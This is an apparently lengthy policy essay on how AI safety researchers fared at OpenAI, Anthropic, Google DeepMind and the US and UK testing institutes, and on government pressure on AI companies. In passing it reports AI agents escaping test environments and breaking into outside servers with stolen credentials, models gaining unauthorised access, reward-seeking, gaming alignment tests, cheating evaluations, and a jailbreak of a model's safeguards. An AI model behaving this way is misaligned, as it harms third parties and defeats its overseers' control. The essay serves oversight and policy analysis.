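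Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) describes a similar cycle at Meta and Google. A company founds a team of idealists and supports it until executives lose interest and cut its funding. Some of the staff then speak out. The company responds by breaking up the team and saying that its work is now everyone's responsibility.

Safety was also everyone's responsibility in Admiral Rickover's reactor office, and that seems to have worked. But the technical sections there had the power to delay important decisions. There is no public sign that the former members of Superalignment had that power on their new teams.

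### Limits on speaking out

Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it. 80,000 Hours notes that the terms also barred those who signed from revealing that the agreements existed. OpenAI ended the practice after a public outcry.

The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, which appears in full in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws weren't enough because they focused on illegal activity, and many of the dangers of AI weren't yet covered by any law. They wanted an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and independent experts, and a promise that companies wouldn't punish staff who went public after other channels had failed. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan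 later wrote to Altman asking how OpenAI protected whistleblowers, and said his public comments didn't match reports of the company's actions.

The people OpenAI had fired by then included Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on the Superalignment team and went on to write the best-known case for a state project. Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, summarises Aschenbrenner's account in *OpenAI #8* and warns that it is only one side of the story. Aschenbrenner says he had written a memo criticising the company's security and had refused to sign a staff letter demanding that the board resign. He says the "leak" for which OpenAI dismissed him was a planning document he had shared with three outside researchers for comment.

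### The dismissals of October 2026

A similar dispute began two years later. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine its internal records of the attack. On 1 October *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. The third, programme manager Jasmine Wang, had coined the term "pacing" for slowing development of the most advanced AI so that safety work can catch up.

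The table lists the reasons the three say they heard, as reported in Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) and NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

| Person | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and nobody told him what he had done wrong |
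| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations, with a hint that he had leaked company secrets | He never shared any |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it |

OpenAI says all three fired researchers repeatedly broke clear rules on handling sensitive information, and that their violations went beyond the work with METR. It also says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

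OpenAI hasn't published the evidence, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Both accounts could be partly true, because a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who annoy it. In a letter to OpenAI's safety leaders, the three said they feared the company would use the firings as an excuse to end its work with METR. They urged OpenAI to keep outside evaluators and preserve its ability to monitor what its models do. A research leader told staff in a memo that OpenAI "strongly" agreed with these recommendations and didn't fire people for raising concerns.

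The uncertainty is a problem for a recruit because an insider who wants outsiders to check a warning has to share information with them, and a broad rule about sensitive information makes that risky. The three say their former colleagues are now afraid to speak. That is hard to verify, since anyone who was afraid would be unlikely to tell a journalist.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and safety has been central to how it presents itself. In 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic reasoned that if one developer paused alone, less careful ones might pull ahead. The model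 by Armstrong and colleagues predicts much the same of a leader with a close rival.

Anthropic's safety staff don't seem to have faced the treatment Leike described, but some left anyway. Joe Benton quit the safety team in late August 2026 to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Benton mostly blames competition, which he thinks pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. Many of his colleagues were terrified by the systems they were building. They felt that less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped, but that they might take part in enormous harm by continuing. Benton's account suggests that a safety team with sympathetic managers can still be unable to make its company safe.

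In July 2026, Anthropic also disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during security tests. An outside firm that built the tests had mistakenly connected them to the open internet. Anthropic told Congress that this error explained the incidents better than misaligned goals did, but it later walked back that statement. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company also acknowledged two alignment problems: the models had engaged in motivated reasoning and had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

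Anthropic added that it had described both tendencies in earlier system cards, the documents that developers publish about a model's behaviour and risks. Its staff had therefore noticed and disclosed the tendencies, but the company hadn't eliminated them. This is uncomfortably similar to the foam problem on the space shuttle, which NASA's engineers had also recorded many times.

Much less is public about Google DeepMind. One current and one former employee signed the 2024 letter on the right to warn. Google also took part with Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI in the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the danger of AI agents running inside the companies without permission. The best-known dispute at Google, over its dismissal of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru in 2020, had little to do with catastrophic risk. The lack of public disputes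 at Google DeepMind could mean that its safety researchers are more content or just more discreet.

### What insiders have achieved

Safety teams have also produced useful research, some of which would have been hard to do anywhere else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026), by a team from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studies reward-seeking, a model's tendency to do whatever its grader will score highly. The grader is the person or program that scores the model's answers during reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring behaviour more common.

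The team took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader favored one thing and that its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it followed. Later versions followed the grader more often. An outside group couldn't have run this experiment without OpenAI's help, because developers don't normally release intermediate versions of a model.

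In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic looked for training that would improve a model's behaviour in situations unlike those in its training. They trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, which cut the models' own misbehaviour to about zero on one test of fictional dilemmas. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

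When the team instead trained a model on cases very similar to the test, its test score rose but its behaviour in separate audits didn't improve. An AGI project's leaders could easily mistake that kind of score for safety, and a good safety researcher could warn them. But neither study shows that a company changed its plans because of what its researchers found.

There is better evidence of influence on company rules. 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic's scaling policy prompted OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar ones. OpenAI's version, the Preparedness Framework, committed the company to pausing development if a model reached a "Critical" level of risk. In August 2026 OpenAI had preliminary evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might be able to carry out cyberattacks at that level, as it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*.

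OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that many other research projects had to wait until they met tougher security standards. This was the first time OpenAI had paused any development for safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The idea behind the pause seems to have spread from Anthropic, which had abandoned it six months earlier.

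The safety staff don't deserve all the credit, because the Hugging Face attack had just embarrassed the company, although OpenAI said the new safeguards weren't a direct reaction to it. The two-week delay was also short compared with the three months in Aschenbrenner's example of a useful delay, and OpenAI has since released a version of Astra to the public. Still, a written threshold seems to have mattered here in a way that the promise of computing power to Superalignment didn't.

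Anthropic has also slowed some of its training and delayed Mythos, one of its most powerful models. Chief executive Dario Amodei listed the delay among several safety decisions that had cost the company money, along with its strict filtering of requests that might help somebody make a biological weapon. He was answering the campaigner Nathan Calvin, whose list of Anthropic's failings included the weaker scaling policy and its heavy spending on speeding up AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), who reproduces the exchange in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that the sacrifices were real but suspects that in several cases other considerations left the company little choice. Neither list shows which decisions would have been different without the safety team.

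### What outside reviewers could confirm

Evaluators have checked some of what Anthropic's safety staff say about its models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes a layered argument about misalignment:

- The models probably can't do much in secret.
- The misalignment that Anthropic knows about would probably do little harm.
- Severe misalignment that affects all of a model's behaviour, but that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely.
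- If it did exist, the company's safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

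This matters for an AGI project because it would be trying to build models capable enough that the strongest part of Anthropic's argument would no longer apply. The project would then have to depend on the parts that METR found weak.

Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of some examples it had withheld from the public version. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it removed nothing, and METR didn't change any of its conclusions. METR had much more access for the report's section on automated research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had criticised the previous version of that section for not adequately supporting Anthropic's claim that the risk was very low.

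Outside review also helped by making insiders check their records again. Anthropic found its first three break-ins by having AI agents search about 141,000 records of tests. While gathering records to send to METR in August, staff found a set the search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in. The company then scanned about 481 million records and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. It found no other cases as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

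Insiders had overlooked other problems for longer. In the same August report, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its filters against chemical and biological weapons (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). The company also raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares an office building with some of them. An accountant with ties that close might have to decline an audit. METR's published disagreements with Anthropic are some evidence of independence, but they don't give it the power to stop a model.

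Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to escape human control, and that a model may do well on alignment tests because it learned to game them during training. An evaluator can confirm that a company ran its tests, but neither the evaluator nor the company's own safety team can yet be sure what good results mean.

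### What the public doesn't see

The public record probably makes insiders look less effective than they are. News of a resignation in protest may reach millions of people, but a researcher who persuades a manager to fix a monitoring system may never mention it outside the company.

Suppose safety staff raise 100 objections in a year and managers accept 60 of them. If outsiders hear about a tenth of the accepted objections and half of the rejected ones, they will know of 6 acceptances and 20 rejections, and will think managers accept 23% of objections instead of 60%. These numbers are invented, and nobody outside the companies knows the real ones.

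Some failures stay hidden too. People who lose an argument may keep quiet because they like their colleagues, own shares in the company or hope to win the next dispute. Companies also advertise their safety research and voluntary pauses.

The number of departures doesn't show much either. Even if Coxon, Benton and the three people OpenAI fired were all among the 90 or so technical safety specialists at the big AI companies in 2025, they would make up less than 6% of that group, which would be ordinary turnover for most employers. The reasons people gave for leaving are more informative than how many left, especially when documents or other witnesses support them. Leike's complaint about computing power concerned a specific public promise, so it is stronger evidence than a general complaint about culture.

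### What would carry over to a state project

A state project could largely remove the commercial pressure that Benton describes. He thinks companies also lack the political will and legal protection to slow down together, because antitrust law might treat an agreement between them as collusion. A government could remove the legal obstacle, with or without merging the companies. But rivalry with China would remain, and officials could use it to justify the same compromises.

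Safety staff in a government project would still depend on their leaders' support. Superalignment began with a founder's backing and ended after he left, and a team that relied on one sympathetic official could disappear just as quickly after an election. Congress could give a safety team a separate budget for computing power, which might protect the team's access better than OpenAI did. But that budget would have to grow with the project, or the team would end up with a tiny share of the computing power, as Superalignment would have even if OpenAI had kept its promise to the team.

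Limits on speech would probably be much stricter in a classified government project. OpenAI gave up its non-disparagement agreements soon after the public found out about them, but a public outcry can't release anyone from laws on classified information. Korbak, Balesni and Wang could say publicly within days what OpenAI had accused them of and why they disagreed. A researcher accused of mishandling secrets in a classified project could lose their clearance and perhaps go to prison, and their defence might also be secret.

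A merger would also remove rival employers. Leike left OpenAI and joined Anthropic in the same month, and he continued his work there. Competition between employers can also help researchers who stay. After Anthropic promised outside evaluators more access in September 2026, Altman said OpenAI would do the same. If all the leading developers belonged to one project, a researcher who quit would lose access to the most advanced models, and the project's leaders would have no competitor's commitments to match.

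Coxon's posts about his resignation from Anthropic reached more than 100 million people overnight, and two of the company's current employees publicly agreed with him, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*. Senator Sanders responded by promising a bill to pause AI development. One House Democrat told Solender (2026) that lawmakers should "act with urgency" (*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). The public might not hear from other researchers who leave.

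The selection problem might then work in the opposite direction. If a state project disclosed a fifth of the objections it accepted but only a twentieth of those it rejected, outsiders in the earlier example would hear of 12 successes and 2 failures. Its safety team would seem to win 86% of its arguments, even though it won no more often than the company's team.

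## What happened to safety researchers in government AI institutes

Since 2023, the United States and Britain have each run an institute that tests the most advanced AI models, and some safety researchers have gone to work at them. These institutes are the closest existing precedent for safety researchers joining a government AGI project, although neither builds AI. The American institute has also been through a change of administration and a fight over who should control it.

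### From safety institute to innovation centre

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement and technical standards. Elizabeth Kelly became the first director in February 2024. Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, joined two months later as head of AI safety. The institute's first budget was $10 million, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*.

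The institute couldn't compel companies to do anything, so it relied on agreements. During Kelly's year in charge, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their models before release (Insurance Journal, 2025). She left in early February 2025, about two weeks after President Trump took office.

That month, Trump announced plans to dismiss 497 NIST employees who were still on probation, according to Lawfare. Probation in a US agency typically lasts a year, and Fortune (2025) pointed out that most of the institute's staff hadn't finished theirs. The institute survived, but a new AGI project would be vulnerable in the same way if the state employed its staff directly, because many of them would be on probation for the first year.

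In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", according to MeriTalk. The institute's language changed more than its work. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that the centre would pay more attention to commercial AI's potential but would keep testing models and writing guidance. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that an early draft of the announcement gave it largely the same duties as before. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* welcomed the change on behalf of an advocacy group as a continuation of the core mission.

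### What the centre's staff achieved

For most of the next year, that description seemed about right. The centre's staff worked with the British institute and found security problems in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems. According to NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), both companies then published accounts of the improvements they made as a result. These accounts are the best public evidence that the staff changed something, because they come from the companies themselves.

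The centre also tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and reported significant security vulnerabilities. It wrote about how AI agents cheat in evaluations, which matters for alignment because cheating can make a model look more capable or better behaved than it is. And it agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government, evaluate AI systems before agencies use them.

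In May 2026 the centre signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its older ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. The new agreements covered tests before and after release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Few independent evaluators could hope for access to all five companies' models. But the agreements were voluntary, and there is no public sign that the centre ever delayed a release.

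### Collin Burns's four days

A month before those agreements, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a safety researcher, to run the centre. He had worked at OpenAI and had been on Anthropic's technical staff since December 2024. He lost the job after four days.

According to MeriTalk, *The Washington Post* reported that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. The administration was in a legal battle with the company, which had told the Pentagon not to use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

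The Commerce Department's account was milder. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that Burns was still onboarding when the department selected Chris Fall instead. An official thanked Burns for being willing to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Someone four days into a job may well still be in onboarding, and "a different direction" describes a decision without explaining it. The link with Anthropic is the only specific public explanation, and the timing fits, but the department hasn't confirmed it.

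If the press reports are right, Burns lost the post because he had worked at Anthropic, before he could do anything in it. He could hardly have planned for this, since he joined Anthropic more than a year before its dispute with the Pentagon. The same application might have succeeded five months later, in September 2026, when Lutnick said "We trust Anthropic" and that the company was "back on the right side", according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026).

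It is hard to say what the centre lost. Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and spent nearly four years at MITRE, a non-profit that does technical research for the government, so he knew Washington much better than most AI researchers do. The centre announced its three new agreements within two weeks of his appointment, though his staff had presumably negotiated most of the terms before he arrived. Burns would have been better at judging what a test result meant, but outsiders rarely see those judgments. His removal could also have discouraged other Anthropic employees from applying, but nobody seems to have measured that.

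### The order to stop publishing

The centre's announcement of its new agreements stayed online for only a few days. Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) reports that staff were told to take the page down and got no explanation. According to a CNN report carried by KEYT, the order came from the White House, which also told the centre to stop communicating with the public and kept it out of meetings with other agencies.

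The Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies fought partly over who should test advanced models, but not over the quality of the centre's tests. Much of the industry wanted the centre to do the testing because it had the technical staff and the agreements. Some people in the administration preferred the National Security Agency (NSA), which already worked with the centre. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* describes a three-way "knife fight" that also involved officials friendly to industry.

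President Trump's executive order of 2 June directed the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. A week later, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out the order. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing.

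Officials had a respectable reason for caution. They feared that Anthropic's Mythos and similar models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and an attacker might learn what to try from a detailed report on such a model. That was a reason to remove details, but the pause covered whole reports. Anthropic released a version of Mythos to the public, with extra safeguards, the same week the pause became known.

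The pause was narrower than some later coverage implied. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from 8 November, says the centre has stopped publishing its research. Yet NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's own page, and NIST's list of news show several publications since June:

- an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June;
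- a joint test with the British institute of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, which found that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks;
- advice on preparing for incidents while training and testing AI;
- draft guidance on measuring how much AI adds to what people can do, open for comment until February 2027.

These publications cover Chinese models and general methods, but there seems to be no new report on a named American model. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained that the reports on Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship, even though the administration had told the centre to study both in its own AI plan.

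The centre's staff can therefore still do useful public work. The Kimi K3 test came out in July, and in August outside researchers reported that the same model had escaped from a testing environment onto the internet. But a researcher who joined to tell Americans about the dangers of American models would have lost the main reason for being there, even though the job was the same.

### Fall's resignation and White House supervision

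Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official said the appointment had always been temporary, according to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns*, although in April the department had simply called him the next director. In a letter to Lutnick, Khanna asked why the White House had "abruptly ousted" both Burns and Fall. The public evidence of an ouster is much stronger for Burns than for Fall.

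Arvind Raman, who had been director of NIST for only three weeks, took over as acting head. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the centre still had none in early November. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reported that Fall was the third testing chief to leave in about a year. However able they were, none had long to protect the staff or win an argument with another agency.

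By October the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI in general. That month the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy.

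A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (2026) reported that relations between the department and Kratsios's office had been tense in September. But a senior Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the centre. If so, the White House had helped run it from about the time Burns lost his job.

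In November two former government officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two former officials spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Critics fear that the White House could change or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

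The new arrangement might give technical staff the direct line to the people in charge that Harris and Harris recommend. But an informal arrangement protects staff poorly. If an official asked them to soften a finding, there might be no record of who asked or whether that person had the authority.

The centre's current mission also limits what its researchers can work on. They are supposed to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The mission doesn't mention loss of control over AI, but it does include guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology and ensuring American dominance of international standards. Someone worried mainly about misaligned AI could probably still find relevant work, such as the research on cheating, but would have to justify it in other terms.

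### The British institute

Britain also announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. It renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, four months before the United States dropped "safety" from its own institute's name. The name changes alone are weak evidence of how either government would treat the staff.

The American centre still gets $10 million a year. Britain has a much smaller AI industry, but the Associated Press puts its institute's budget at about eight times that amount.

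The British institute has also recruited people from AI companies and kept them. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, came from OpenAI and also advises the prime minister on AI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In Washington, by contrast, Burns apparently lost his post because of his background at Anthropic.

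Transformer also compares what the two institutes found. OpenAI's published account of its 5.6 model and Anthropic's account of Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that the American centre found. This comparison is fairer than most because both institutes had agreements with the same companies. But the companies chose what to list, and the centre could have reported other problems privately or through classified channels. The British institute also has eight times the money, so it should find more.

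Like the American centre, the British institute has no regulatory powers of its own. According to Transformer, it nevertheless has more influence across government, because it contributes to the work of regulators and works with the National Cyber Security Centre. British security agencies seem to have been partners of the institute, whereas American ones were possible replacements for the civilian testers.

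### Why the British staff have had more room

The evidence that British staff are freer to publish is fairly weak. Their findings appear in companies' documents, and the joint report on Kimi K3 came out during the American pause. No British order to stop publishing has become public, but ministers may not have had a strong reason to issue one.

American officials had more at stake than British ones. Most of the leading AI companies are American, and a government that wants them to beat China may not want its own testers to publicise their faults. A British minister has much less to lose when Britain's institute finds faults in an American model. If Britain had a national champion, or were building AGI itself, its institute might face the same pressure.

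Political support has probably helped too. The British institute began under a Conservative government and continued under Labour after the 2024 election, whereas the American one became linked with the president who founded it. The British staff are free even though they work closely with politicians, and one of their leaders advises the prime minister. This closeness seems to have helped them because the politicians wanted their advice, and it could become a problem under a prime minister who didn't.

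Evaluators at government institutes outside the United States also depend on American companies for voluntary access to new models, which gives them a reason to be tactful about the models they have already tested. The US government can also block access regardless of what the companies want, as it briefly did for foreign users of Anthropic's two newest models in June 2026.

### Whether a larger project would treat its staff differently

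An AGI project would be far larger than the centre, whose budget is one thirty-thousandth of what the largest cloud companies expected to spend on infrastructure in 2025. Officials could replace Burns with little disruption because no company needed the centre's approval and no government programme stopped when its director left. But an AGI project might have to stop if it lost the people who understood its models.

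A project would also find it harder to reject people because of where they had worked. The centre needed one director, and the department already had another candidate. A project that needed several hundred experienced researchers would have to hire many of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, even if the president was in a dispute with one of those companies at the time.

But those are mainly reasons to look after the people who build the models. Officials could still treat a separate safety team much as they treated the centre, unless the project needed that team's approval to go ahead. Sandia's engineers had this kind of power over new bombs, but the centre's staff have never had it over a model.

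Greater importance could also increase the political exposure. The centre lost its freedom to publish on American models after officials began to see those models as a threat to national security. Until then it had been fairly obscure, which may have protected it. An AGI project would have the president's attention from the first day. Its safety staff might get quick answers and plenty of computing power, but they might also face much closer control over what they said and whom they hired.

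Congress could give safety staff more legal protection. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, wants to make the centre a permanent part of NIST by law. That would make it harder to abolish, but wouldn't necessarily stop an administration from replacing the director or classifying the results.

Outside support hasn't been enough so far. In *CAISI Letter*, Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked Kratsios and Cairncross to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". Khanna, a Democrat, asked similar questions in August, and OpenAI wanted policymakers to give the centre more money and support. In November the centre still had no permanent head, and its budget hadn't changed. Budd's letter cites a newspaper as its source for the halt. If the centre's work had been classified from the start, he might not have known to ask.

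## How the US government has used its power over AI companies

The government's testing centre never had the power to compel AI companies to do anything, but other officials have that power and used it several times in 2026. Many of these officials work in departments that might run or supervise an AGI project. Some of their actions pushed companies to be more careful, some pushed them to be less careful, and some mainly gave the government more control.

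### The dispute over Claude's limits

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. The terms for the Defense Department's use banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI kills without a person deciding. With both bans in force, the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

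That autumn the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans. Amodei argued that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law didn't address. He also said that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. The second reason is the kind of judgement a safety team makes, because it depends on how the model behaves in tests. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract allow any lawful use, under a heading that included "Out with Utopian Idealism".

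Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the new terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a legal category for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Lin pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat Anthropic as a danger to national security in one case and as essential to it in the other.

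Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. Before the deadline the next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. Agencies quickly complied, and the one responsible for nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders. The Pentagon still wanted up to six more months of service from Anthropic. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei about the unfinished contract and said "we are very close here".

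The Pentagon had a serious argument. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the bans. A commander in the middle of an operation can't be expected to wait for a supplier's permission. Michael also warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a battle, but in court Anthropic showed that it couldn't access, change or shut down a model after delivering it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI.

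The Pentagon wanted less caution about two dangerous uses of Claude and more control over the decision about when it was ready for them. The Pentagon does test each new Claude model before using it, so this doesn't show that it was careless about AI in general. But a researcher on a government project who judged a model too unreliable for a weapon could expect similar pressure.

### What the courts decided

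Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different laws to designate it. The table lists the main rulings.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 26 March | District court, San Francisco | Temporarily blocked the designation under a defence procurement law |
| 8 April | Appeals court, Washington | Refused to suspend the designation under the Supply Chain Security Act while the case continued |
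| 27 August | District court, San Francisco | Struck down the first designation, along with the wider bans on agencies and contractors |
| 25 September | Appeals court, Washington | Upheld the second designation by two votes to one |

Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its speech. In its own four-page justification, the Pentagon complained that the company had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The majority in Washington disagreed about the cause. Judge Gregory Katsas, in the opinion quoted in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), noted that Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding and had still won a large contract. The department acted only after the company refused a contract term the department considered essential.

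Katsas also accepted the Pentagon's fear of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law didn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

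If the majority is right, a company may campaign for safety limits without being punished, but can lose its place as a supplier if it insists on them. A safety researcher could be in a similar position if their managers let them raise objections but not refuse an order.

Judges may also be reluctant to intervene during a crisis. In April the appeals court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's AI supply during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Officials running an AGI project could make the same argument about a race with China.

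The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it, but Lin's ruling stops it from making contractors cut all ties with Anthropic. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

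Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but it could afford to sue and had allies, including employees of OpenAI and Google who filed a brief on its side. A researcher inside a classified project would have far less money and might not be allowed to tell possible allies about the dispute.

### Taking Mythos and Fable off the market

On 12 June the government restricted Anthropic's models more tightly than the company itself had. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that Anthropic switched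 off both models for every customer to make sure it complied. Ten days earlier, the president's executive order had rejected licensing in favour of a voluntary process.

The government didn't publish the letter. According to The Standing's *Commerce Department forces Anthropic to disable two AI models* (2026), officials believed somebody had found a way to get around Fable's safeguards (a "jailbreak"), but the letter gave no details. Fable was the version for the general public. Mythos had some of its cybersecurity safeguards removed and was available only to vetted organisations, so a jailbreak of Fable might have given anyone abilities that Anthropic had tried to reserve for those organisations.

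The order was poorly suited to that problem, because American criminals can use a jailbreak as easily as foreign ones, and the vetted users of Mythos didn't need a jailbreak. The government probably chose export controls because it could impose them immediately. The order also affected the NSA, which was using the latest version of Mythos, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026).

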